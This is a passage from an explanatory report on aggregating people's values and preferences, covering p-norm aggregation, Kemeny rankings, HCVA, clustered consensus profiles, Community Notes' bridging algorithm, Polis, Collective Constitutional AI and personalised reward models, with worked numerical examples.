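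|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group at p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group at p = 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Group at p = infinity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At p = 1, the group prefers security to freedom, freedom to tradition, and tradition to security, which is Condorcet's paradox again. The mean produces the same cycle in a milder form, and so does every other finite p. At p = 3, each entry is about 0.59. The cycle disappears only at p = ∞, where the group is indifferent between all three values.

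Nothing in the method prevents cycles in the group's preferences. The formula adds up the gaps for each entry separately, and neither paper requires the group's preferences to form an order. The two applications avoid cycles because of their data. The European example compares only two values, and a cycle needs at least three. The Dutch example combines ranking positions, which are numbers and so always have an order.

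Abia Alonso and colleagues use a different formula, which searches only among possible value systems and measures the distance between whole systems. If the group requires an order, the result therefore can't be a cycle. Their classic example is the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that reverses the fewest of the members' pairwise preferences. In the table, Ana's ranking reverses two of Ben's preferences and two of Cleo's, for a total of four. Ben's and Cleo's rankings also total four, and the other three possible rankings total five each. The rule therefore returns a three-way tie between the members' own rankings, all of which are consistent.

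Restricting the search in this way takes more computation. Ten values can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty in more than two billion billion. Computers can avoid checking every order, but the problem is still hard in general. This is one reason to consider the most representative member, who can be found just by comparing the members with each other. The limit of 2 − 2/n also applies to rankings when distance is the number of reversed pairs.

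A consistent result can still fit people badly, as the example of the 60 and 40 residents showed. The choice of p also matters in a restricted search. With p = 1 the search minimizes the total distance, and with p = infinity it minimizes the distance from the worst-fitted person. Abia Alonso and colleagues measure distance between whole profiles, so their worst-fitted person is the one whose profile differs most from the result overall, rather than on a single entry.

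### Who chooses p?

Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest p = 1 for a budget vote with high, representative turnout, and p = infinity where a minority needs special care, such as when a city decides whether to replace stairs with ramps. They suggest a value in between when poorer residents are less likely to vote. But the effect of p depends only on how unusual an answer is. If the most unusual answers come from wealthy residents, raising p will give those residents more influence. A city that knows which groups had low turnout could correct for it more directly by giving more weight to those groups' answers.

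The same p can also affect parts of a profile differently. In the earlier European calculations with population weights, p = 2.5 gave a result closer to the egalitarian one for judgments and closer to the utilitarian one for preferences. Lera Leri looks for a transition point, where the group's profile is equally far from the results at p = 1 and p = infinity. This point was near 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data.

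In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri propose letting the agents influence p. Their method, HCVA, collects the agents' preferences between ethical principles as well as between values. It combines the preferences between principles at many settings of p, averages the results, and selects the p whose result is closest to that average. It then uses this p to combine the agents' values and judgments.

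They tested the method on 23 countries in the European Social Survey, with tradition and hedonism as the values and an EU-wide benefit scheme as the action. They treated agreement with the statement that differences in living standards should be small as support for egalitarianism, and disagreement as support for utilitarianism. HCVA selected p = 2.5. They then counted each country as a vote for the method whose profile was closest to its own.

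| Method | First choices | Median gap between countries and the group |
|---|---|---|
| HCVA (p = 2.5) | 10 | 0.114 |
| Transition point (p = 2.2) | 7 | 0.062 |
| p = 1 | 4 | 0.318 |
| p = 10, standing in for infinity | 1 | 0.651 |
| Several values of p at once | 1 | 0.076 |

HCVA won the most votes, but its median gap was nearly twice that of the transition point. The two profiles are almost identical: HCVA gives tradition a preference of 0.36 over hedonism, the transition point gives it 0.35, and their judgments of the benefit scheme match to two decimal places. Trevorrow and Ajmeri also ran eight tests with artificial preferences between principles, and the transition point won seven. HCVA won only when the principles closely matched the agents' values.

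The way HCVA selects p is also puzzling because, read literally, the procedure would select the same p if every country's view of equality were reversed. This would reverse all the combined preferences and their average, so the same p would still be closest. The selection therefore depends on how spread out the views are, but not on which principle has more support. In a simpler version, members could say which p they want after seeing its effects, though the group would still need a rule for combining their answers.

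### Comparing decisions instead of numbers

All these methods measure how far apart two profiles are, but members may care more about what the group does. Abia Alonso and colleagues propose a principle they call minimal decision divergence: the group's profile should lead to decisions as similar as possible to the ones its members' own profiles would lead to. For a city budget, this means working out which projects each resident's profile would favor, then looking for a group profile that would lead to a similar set. The researchers have not yet developed an algorithm for this.

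In the example of the four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing, group weights that gave 35 per cent to power would make the second friend's ratings favour the private car instead of car sharing. The first friend's decision would stay the same.

Looking only at decisions can also lose information that the weights contain. Suppose a town will install security cameras if security has more than half the weight and will otherwise build a park. Three residents give security 51 per cent and two give it 10 per cent. The mean is 34.6 per cent, which favours the park. A group that tries to overrule as few people as possible would choose the cameras, even though the three supporters are almost indifferent. The result also depends on which decisions the group expects to face. Adding ten more proposals about security could change the group's profile even if nobody's values had changed.

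### Keeping several profiles

A group with very different members could keep several profiles instead of one. In Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' proposed method, each agent has a profile and two tolerances, which set how far it would compromise on its weights and on its ratings. Two agents start out linked if the differences between their profiles are within both agents' tolerances.

The agents then adjust their profiles in small steps. Each step moves an agent's profile towards those of the agents it is linked to, but also back towards its own original profile. After every step, the method breaks links between agents whose profiles have moved too far apart and links those whose profiles have become close enough. Eventually the agents form separate groups, and all the agents in a group have the same profile.

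The pull is stronger on values that an agent cares about. The loss from each compromise is:

loss = (gap / (1 − agent's weight on the value))²

Among the four friends, the first gives safety a weight of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.6. Moving a rating under safety by one point carries a penalty of 1.56 for the first friend and 6.25 for the second. The four friends' ratings of the private car for safety are 7, 3, 3 and 1, with a mean of 3.5. If all four ended up in one group, their agreed rating would be about 3.06, closer to the second friend's 3. Within each group, the method therefore still averages ratings, but it gives more influence to people who care more about that value.

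This averaging does less damage because the members of a group are similar. The flatmates who disagreed about quiet and parties would each form their own group, so averaging would add no conflict to either profile.

The tolerances may offer less protection than they appear to, because the rule for links compares the agents' current profiles with each other, not the final agreement with each agent's original profile. Suppose four agents start at 0, 2, 4 and 6 on one value, each with a tolerance of 2.5. At first, only neighbours are linked. If the pull back is weak, they all move closer together and settle at 3. The agents that started at 0 and 6 have each moved by 3, which is more than the 2.5 they said they would accept. A final check against the original profiles would detect this.

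### How much do several profiles help?

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the same two surveys, this time with 876 Dutch participants and 36 European countries. The participants had not stated any tolerances, so the researchers gave everyone the same one. They based it on the distances between pairs of profiles, using a cutoff such as the first quartile, which is the distance that a quarter of all pairs fall below.

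| Tolerance | Groups in the Dutch consultation | Groups of European countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not tested |

With lower tolerances, the agreements fitted people's profiles more closely, and fewer people had a very poor fit. In the Dutch data, the median tolerance gave almost the same range of results as the lowest, with 8 groups instead of 45. In the European data, even two groups greatly narrowed the range of losses compared with the single profiles from Lera-Leri's method. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues measured these gains with their own loss formula, which their method minimises and Lera-Leri's does not.

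Smaller groups also make a close fit easier. If every participant had their own group, the fit would be perfect even if no two participants agreed. When the European countries formed two groups instead of one, the average distance between the weights of countries in the same group fell from 0.33 to 0.16. As with the raters' written value profiles, this doesn't prove that there are two distinct camps, because splitting countries spread evenly along a line into two halves would have the same effect. The natural test would compare the method with an ordinary clustering method that produces the same number of groups, but the study compared it only with single profiles.

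One of the two European groups contained mainly Eastern European countries, plus Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity. The other was mainly Western European and leaned towards permissiveness. Under religiosity, one group's agreement rated same-sex parents at −0.62 and the other's at 0.11. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to the more religious group, but the country figures published by Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest the opposite, so the labels may have been swapped.

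### When the groups must share one decision

Several profiles are most useful when each group can act on its own. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas if people with similar values live near each other. If they don't, or if one policy has to cover everyone, the disagreement remains. With the median tolerance, one of the eight Dutch groups ranked becoming a major energy supplier the best policy and another ranked it the worst.

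Lera Leri plans to find communities with similar values, combine the profiles within each community, and then combine the communities. If both steps use the mean and each community is weighted by its size, this gives the same profile as averaging everyone at once. If 60 people give security 80 per cent and 40 give it 20 per cent, the result is 56 per cent either way.

Giving each community an equal say would change the result to 50 per cent, but influence would then depend on where the boundaries between communities are drawn. With the lowest tolerance, the Dutch participants formed one large group and many tiny ones, often with only one member. If each group had one vote, one person with unusual values would have as much influence as hundreds of people who agreed with one another. People could also gain votes by splitting into smaller groups.

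Taking medians at both steps has a different problem, because the result can go against the majority. Suppose nine people answer yes or no in three groups of three. In two of the groups, two people say yes and one says no. In the third, everyone says no. The median is yes in two of the three groups, so the final result is yes, although five of the nine people said no. This would not happen if the groups had formed around similar answers to this question, but it could if they had formed around other values.

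Groups can share some decisions without merging their profiles. A city can divide a budget in proportion to the size of each group, and a committee can let groups take turns over a series of decisions. For a single decision that can't be divided or repeated, the city could draw one group's profile at random, giving larger groups a better chance. This would keep the chosen profile intact and give every group a chance of being chosen, but the other groups' profiles would have no effect on the decision.

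## How do systems that use latent dimensions perform?

Some systems use latent dimensions to identify who usually disagrees with whom, then favour options that people on different sides support. Community Notes on the social media platform X does this with notes about misleading posts, and the online discussion tool Polis does it with statements of opinion. A newer kind of system, used to train chatbots, describes each person by a few dimensions but isn't designed to find options that everyone can accept.

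### How Community Notes chooses

Volunteers on X write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The platform, then called Twitter, began testing the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be "helpful", a rule that a coordinated group could exploit by voting together. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement that they developed at Twitter. It predicts each rating with a formula:

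predicted rating = general level + rater term + note term + (rater's position × note's position)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The rater term measures how lenient a rater is. Raters and notes each have a position on a single latent dimension, with zero in the middle. When a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note term is the part of a note's appeal that neither leniency nor positions explain. X shows the note if this term is at least 0.40.

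The algorithm chooses the numbers that best fit all the ratings, so the dimension is whichever one explains most of the disagreement. Raters are not labelled as left-wing or right-wing. The algorithm also penalises large numbers, by 0.15 times the square of each note or rater term and 0.03 times the square of each position. Because the penalty on positions is five times smaller, the algorithm explains a note's popularity by its position, rather than by the note's own term, where it can. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same penalties and the same threshold for the core of the current system.

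Suppose the general level is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and the algorithm has placed left-wing raters at 1 and right-wing raters at −1. Three notes receive 20 ratings each.

| | Left-wing raters who found it helpful | Right-wing raters who found it helpful | Average rating | Note's position | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | no |
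| Note B | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.44 | yes |
| Note C | 20 of 20 | no raters | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.12 | no |

Note A has a higher average rating than note B but a lower final score. Its average is 1 among left-wing raters and 0 among right-wing raters, so the midpoint is 0.5, and subtracting the general level of 0.3 leaves 0.2. Note B's midpoint is 0.75, which leaves 0.45, or 0.44 after the penalties. Note C has the highest average, but it is impossible to tell from its ratings whether it is a good note or just a left-wing one. Because of the penalties, the system attributes about five-sixths of note C's extra appeal to its position.

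In this example the note term is still an average, but it averages the two sides instead of the individual raters, so it corrects for one side having more raters. It does not require a majority on each side. If all 16 left-wing raters and two of the four right-wing raters had liked note A, its note term would also have been 0.45, because unanimous support on the left would have offset the weaker support on the right.

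Community Notes combines judgments about individual notes, not values. Someone may rate a note as helpful because it is accurate, because it is well written or because it embarrasses a politician they dislike. But the same formula can work with material closer to values. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied it to Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders' votes on whether they agreed with statements, and used the equivalent of the note term to find statements with support on both sides.

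### What the notes achieve

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm by surveying Twitter users, showing some a misleading tweet alone and others the tweet with a note. In the December 2021 survey, people who saw a note chosen by the new method were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note, while those who saw a note chosen by the old 84 per cent rule were 22 per cent less likely. Democrats found the new method's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful.

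Twitter used that survey to choose between several algorithms, which tends to overstate the performance of the one chosen. In a second survey the following April, the reduction was 26 per cent, although this survey included notes that did not meet the standard for publication. Twitter also ran an experiment on the platform, in which users who saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or share the posts.

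These results measure how notes affect readers. They are only indirect evidence that the notes are accurate, because a false but persuasive note could have the same effects.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 213 million ratings of 2.3 million Community Notes and found that X had published only 10.85 per cent of the notes. The share was 27 per cent for notes about scams and fraud, but 6.7 per cent for immigration and 6.3 per cent for Israel and Gaza. A system based on agreement between opponents will publish less on subjects that divide them, but misleading posts on those subjects may do the most harm. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study of 13 countries by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, which found that Community Notes did too little about polarising content around elections.

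The rule can also delay or block a note because too few people have rated it. Notes in Greek received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8 per cent of the Greek notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek share rose to 11.7 per cent, close to the global figure, so the shortage of raters accounts for most of the gap. X also adds some delay deliberately. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), it gives provisionally helpful notes time to gather more ratings before their status settles, and it looks for cliques of raters who act together.

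Such safeguards respond to a real weakness. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, described by Andreou and Sirivianos, small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared, and the algorithm suppressed many helpful notes. In ordinary use, the busiest 1 per cent of raters supply 23 per cent of the ratings, so a small number of people have a large influence on where the dimension lies.

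As a safeguard, the 2022 version gave notes provisional labels and then removed raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66 per cent of the time. Together with a similar test for note writers, this removed about half of all raters. This filtering can exclude careless or malicious people, but it also counts against anyone who often disagrees with the result for good reasons. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) argues, in Andreou and Sirivianos's summary, that moderation by consensus pressures raters in the minority to adopt the majority's view. It proposes weighting raters by how reliable they have proved to be instead of by how often they agree.

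### A disagreement that one dimension misses

Wojcik and colleagues used a single dimension because they had little data and a second dimension barely improved their predictions. They expected to add more dimensions as more people took part. More than a million raters have since taken part, but every scoring model X uses still places people along a single dimension.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one dimension is enough. They fitted the model with different numbers of dimensions and used each version to predict ratings they had set aside.

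| Number of latent dimensions | Typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.289 |

The second dimension clearly improves the predictions, and the third adds almost nothing. To check that the improvement was not a product of the method, the ratings were shuffled at random and two dimensions were fitted again. The second dimension still accounted for half of the variance in notes' positions, but it no longer improved the predictions. This illustrates Goetz's warning that an analyst can always extract dimensions from data, whether or not they mean anything.

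The first dimension appears to be left against right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on it. This label is less certain than the first. When they estimated raters' positions from other topics only, a second dimension still helped to predict how those raters judged notes about COVID and Ukraine, so it reflects something lasting about the raters, but it did not clearly match the dimension they had labelled trust.

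Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5 per cent of those nearest the middle of the second dimension and 11.7 per cent of those furthest from it. Under the present rule, adding a second dimension to the model would not get the unpublished notes published.

Suppose 10 left-wing and 10 right-wing raters judge a note about a vaccine, and half of each side trusts health agencies. Everyone who trusts the agencies finds the note helpful, and nobody else does. The average rating is 0.5, so with a general level of 0.3 the note term is 0.2. Adding a dimension for trust leaves the note term at 0.2 and only shows that the ratings split over trust, whereas the note looks mediocre in the one-dimensional model.

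The missing dimension does matter if one of the camps it would reveal has more raters. Suppose eight of the 10 raters on each political side trust the agencies, so the note's average rating is now 0.8. A model with only the political dimension gives the note a note term of 0.50 and publishes it, because left and right appear to agree. A model with both dimensions would treat it like note A, give it 0.20 and keep it hidden. A model that leaves out a dimension can therefore publish a note that an entire camp opposes.

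This effect seems small on average in X's data. Among notes that barely divided left from right, the average note term fell from 0.79 near the middle of the second dimension to 0.58 at its edges in the one-dimensional model, and from 0.80 to 0.56 in the two-dimensional model. X's bigger decision is which divides it wants a note to bridge. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open, but point out that requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement across either one would be more permissive.

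### How Polis finds agreement

Participants in a Polis discussion vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and can add their own. Polis uses principal component analysis to place everyone on a two-dimensional map, and a clustering method groups people who are close together. Polis can then show which statements set each group apart and which have support in every group.

To measure support across groups, Polis multiplies together the estimated probabilities that a member of each group agrees:

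group-aware consensus = (probability of agreeing in group 1) × (probability of agreeing in group 2) × …

In this invented example, the larger group has twice as many members as the smaller one.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | All participants | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 100% | 70% | 90% | 0.70 |
| Statement 2 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

As with notes A and B, the statement with more support overall comes second. But multiplying the groups' levels of support penalises uneven support more than the midpoint that Community Notes in effect uses. Support of 100 per cent in one group and 50 per cent in the other has the same midpoint as 75 per cent in both, but its product is 0.50 instead of 0.56. If nobody in one group agrees, the score is zero however many people elsewhere do.

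The result depends on how many groups Polis finds. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis discussions, reports that Polis searches for the best number of groups only between two and five. The search therefore cannot return a single group, even if participants' opinions vary smoothly. If 86 per cent of each group supports a statement, its score is 0.74 with two groups and 0.64 with three. Each update also starts from the previous map and groups, so the order in which votes arrive could affect the result.

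Polis comes closer to combining values than Community Notes does, because many of its statements concern what people think should happen. But it returns only a list of acceptable statements, with no weights and no method for resolving conflicts between them.

### A constitution drawn from public input

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of written principles that the model uses to compare possible responses. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations replaced this list with one from the public.

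The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, though only people who had already read about and discussed generative AI could take part. They supplied 21 statements to start the discussion. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that a constitution couldn't put into effect, 275 remained, so most people had not voted on most of the statements.

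Polis divided the participants into two groups. Huang and colleagues give the group sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants, but the consensus score does not depend on them. The researchers ranked the statements by that score and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This produced a cut-off of 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent in each.

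Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the cut-off only to make the two constitutions comparable. They also merged similar statements by hand, so that an idea would not gain influence just because many people had proposed it. This is the same decision as whether to count five survey items about tradition once or five times, but they made it by reading the statements rather than by looking at correlations.

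About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| | Public constitution | Company constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
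| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The two models' difference in helpfulness was within the margin of error, and their difference in harmlessness was only just outside it. The public model gave less stereotyped answers in all nine categories of a test for social bias. Its answers to political questions did not lean more liberal or conservative than the other model's, but they matched every group's answers slightly less well. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion.

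These results show that a company can train a usable model on principles from the public, but they provide less evidence about whether latent dimensions helped to choose those principles. Participants agreed about most statements, with a median consensus score of 0.70, so an ordinary vote would probably have selected many of the same ones. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution.

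Participants voted on each principle separately, which left the model to handle conflicts between them. The public constitution includes one principle to choose the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible" and another to choose the one that is "the least dangerous or hateful". These conflict when someone asks how to make a poison, and no vote established which should take priority. Huang and colleagues say that such trade-offs need much more human attention. The public constitution is therefore not a value profile, which would at least give each principle a weight.

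*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the experiment as a step towards more democratic ways of setting rules for AI, but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. That warning seems too harsh for the two groups that Polis found, because a statement needed broad support in both to pass, but it is fair for minorities that Polis did not find.

Suppose 100 people form two political groups of 50, and five people in each group belong to a religious minority. All 10 reject a statement about religion that everyone else accepts. Support is 90 per cent in both groups, so the score is 0.81 and the statement passes. If Polis had put the minority in a third group, the score would have been zero. The protection therefore depends on whether the minority's disagreement is large enough to affect the map, which is least likely when the minority is small and differs from others on only a few statements.

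### Reward models for different people

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. To build one, they show people pairs of responses and record which they choose. The usual method pools everyone's choices to learn one score for each response. A larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted probability that a person will prefer the higher-scoring response.

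Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, replace the single score with a few shared ones and give each person their own weights:

person's score for a response = (weight 1 × reward 1) + (weight 2 × reward 2) + …

Each person's weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Nobody decides in advance what the rewards measure. An existing reward model describes each response with a long list of numbers, and the method learns to turn these into a few rewards while it learns the weights of the people in the training data. For a new person, it keeps the rewards fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes just a few comparisons. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) has a similar aim.

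This resembles a value profile in which everyone interprets each value the same way and differs only in how much weight they give it. But the weights come from choices between chatbot responses, and a learned reward may reflect something people wouldn't call a value, such as a taste for long answers.

Bose and colleagues tested how often the scores predicted which of two responses a person preferred. Random guessing would be right half the time. The figures below combine results for people whose choices helped train the rewards and people who were new to the system.

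| Data | People | One pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very different tastes | 2,000 simulated | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| PersonalLLM, similar tastes | 2,000 simulated | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 100 training comparisons per person | 40 real | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| The same, with 150 training comparisons | 40 real | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM, conversations with chatbots | 1,286 real | 62.5% | 71.0% |

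The test on simulated people is the easiest, because their preferences were weighted sums of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The gains among real people are more informative. On the Reddit data, LoRe's advantage halved when each person in the training group supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100.

The most impressive result is on PRISM, where LoRe predicted new people's choices correctly 71 per cent of the time with only about four examples per person, compared with 61 per cent for the pooled model. The dataset is small, however. Sorensen and colleagues also used PRISM, but they found their results on it noisy, and they concentrated on larger datasets.

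Better predictions of individuals' preferences do not determine what a group should do. Suppose LoRe has learned one reward for detail and one for brevity. A long answer scores 3 for detail and 0 for brevity, and a short answer scores 0 for detail and 2 for brevity. Ana gives detail a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and Ben gives detail 0.2 and brevity 0.8.

| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
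| Ana | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Average weights | 1.65 | 0.9 |

A chatbot that talks to Ana and Ben separately can give Ana the long answer and Ben the short one, so it doesn't need to combine their preferences. If they have to share one answer, LoRe offers no rule for choosing it. Averaging their weights favours the long answer, as does averaging their scores directly, because averaging along latent dimensions gives the same result as a plain average. Tzeng and Dignum describe combining values as a problem of ethics and social choice as well as optimisation. A more accurate model of each person gives a group better information, but the group still has to decide whose preferences should prevail.

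Individual profiles can't capture tastes that the learned rewards leave out. Suppose Cleo likes funny answers, and one joke is longer and less detailed than a plain reply. The plain reply scores higher on both learned rewards, so it scores higher overall under any non-negative weights that add up to 1. LoRe therefore predicts that Cleo will probably prefer the plain reply, however many times she has chosen the joke. A reward for humour would solve this, but LoRe is unlikely to learn one if few people in the training data share her taste, because each person counts equally in the fit.
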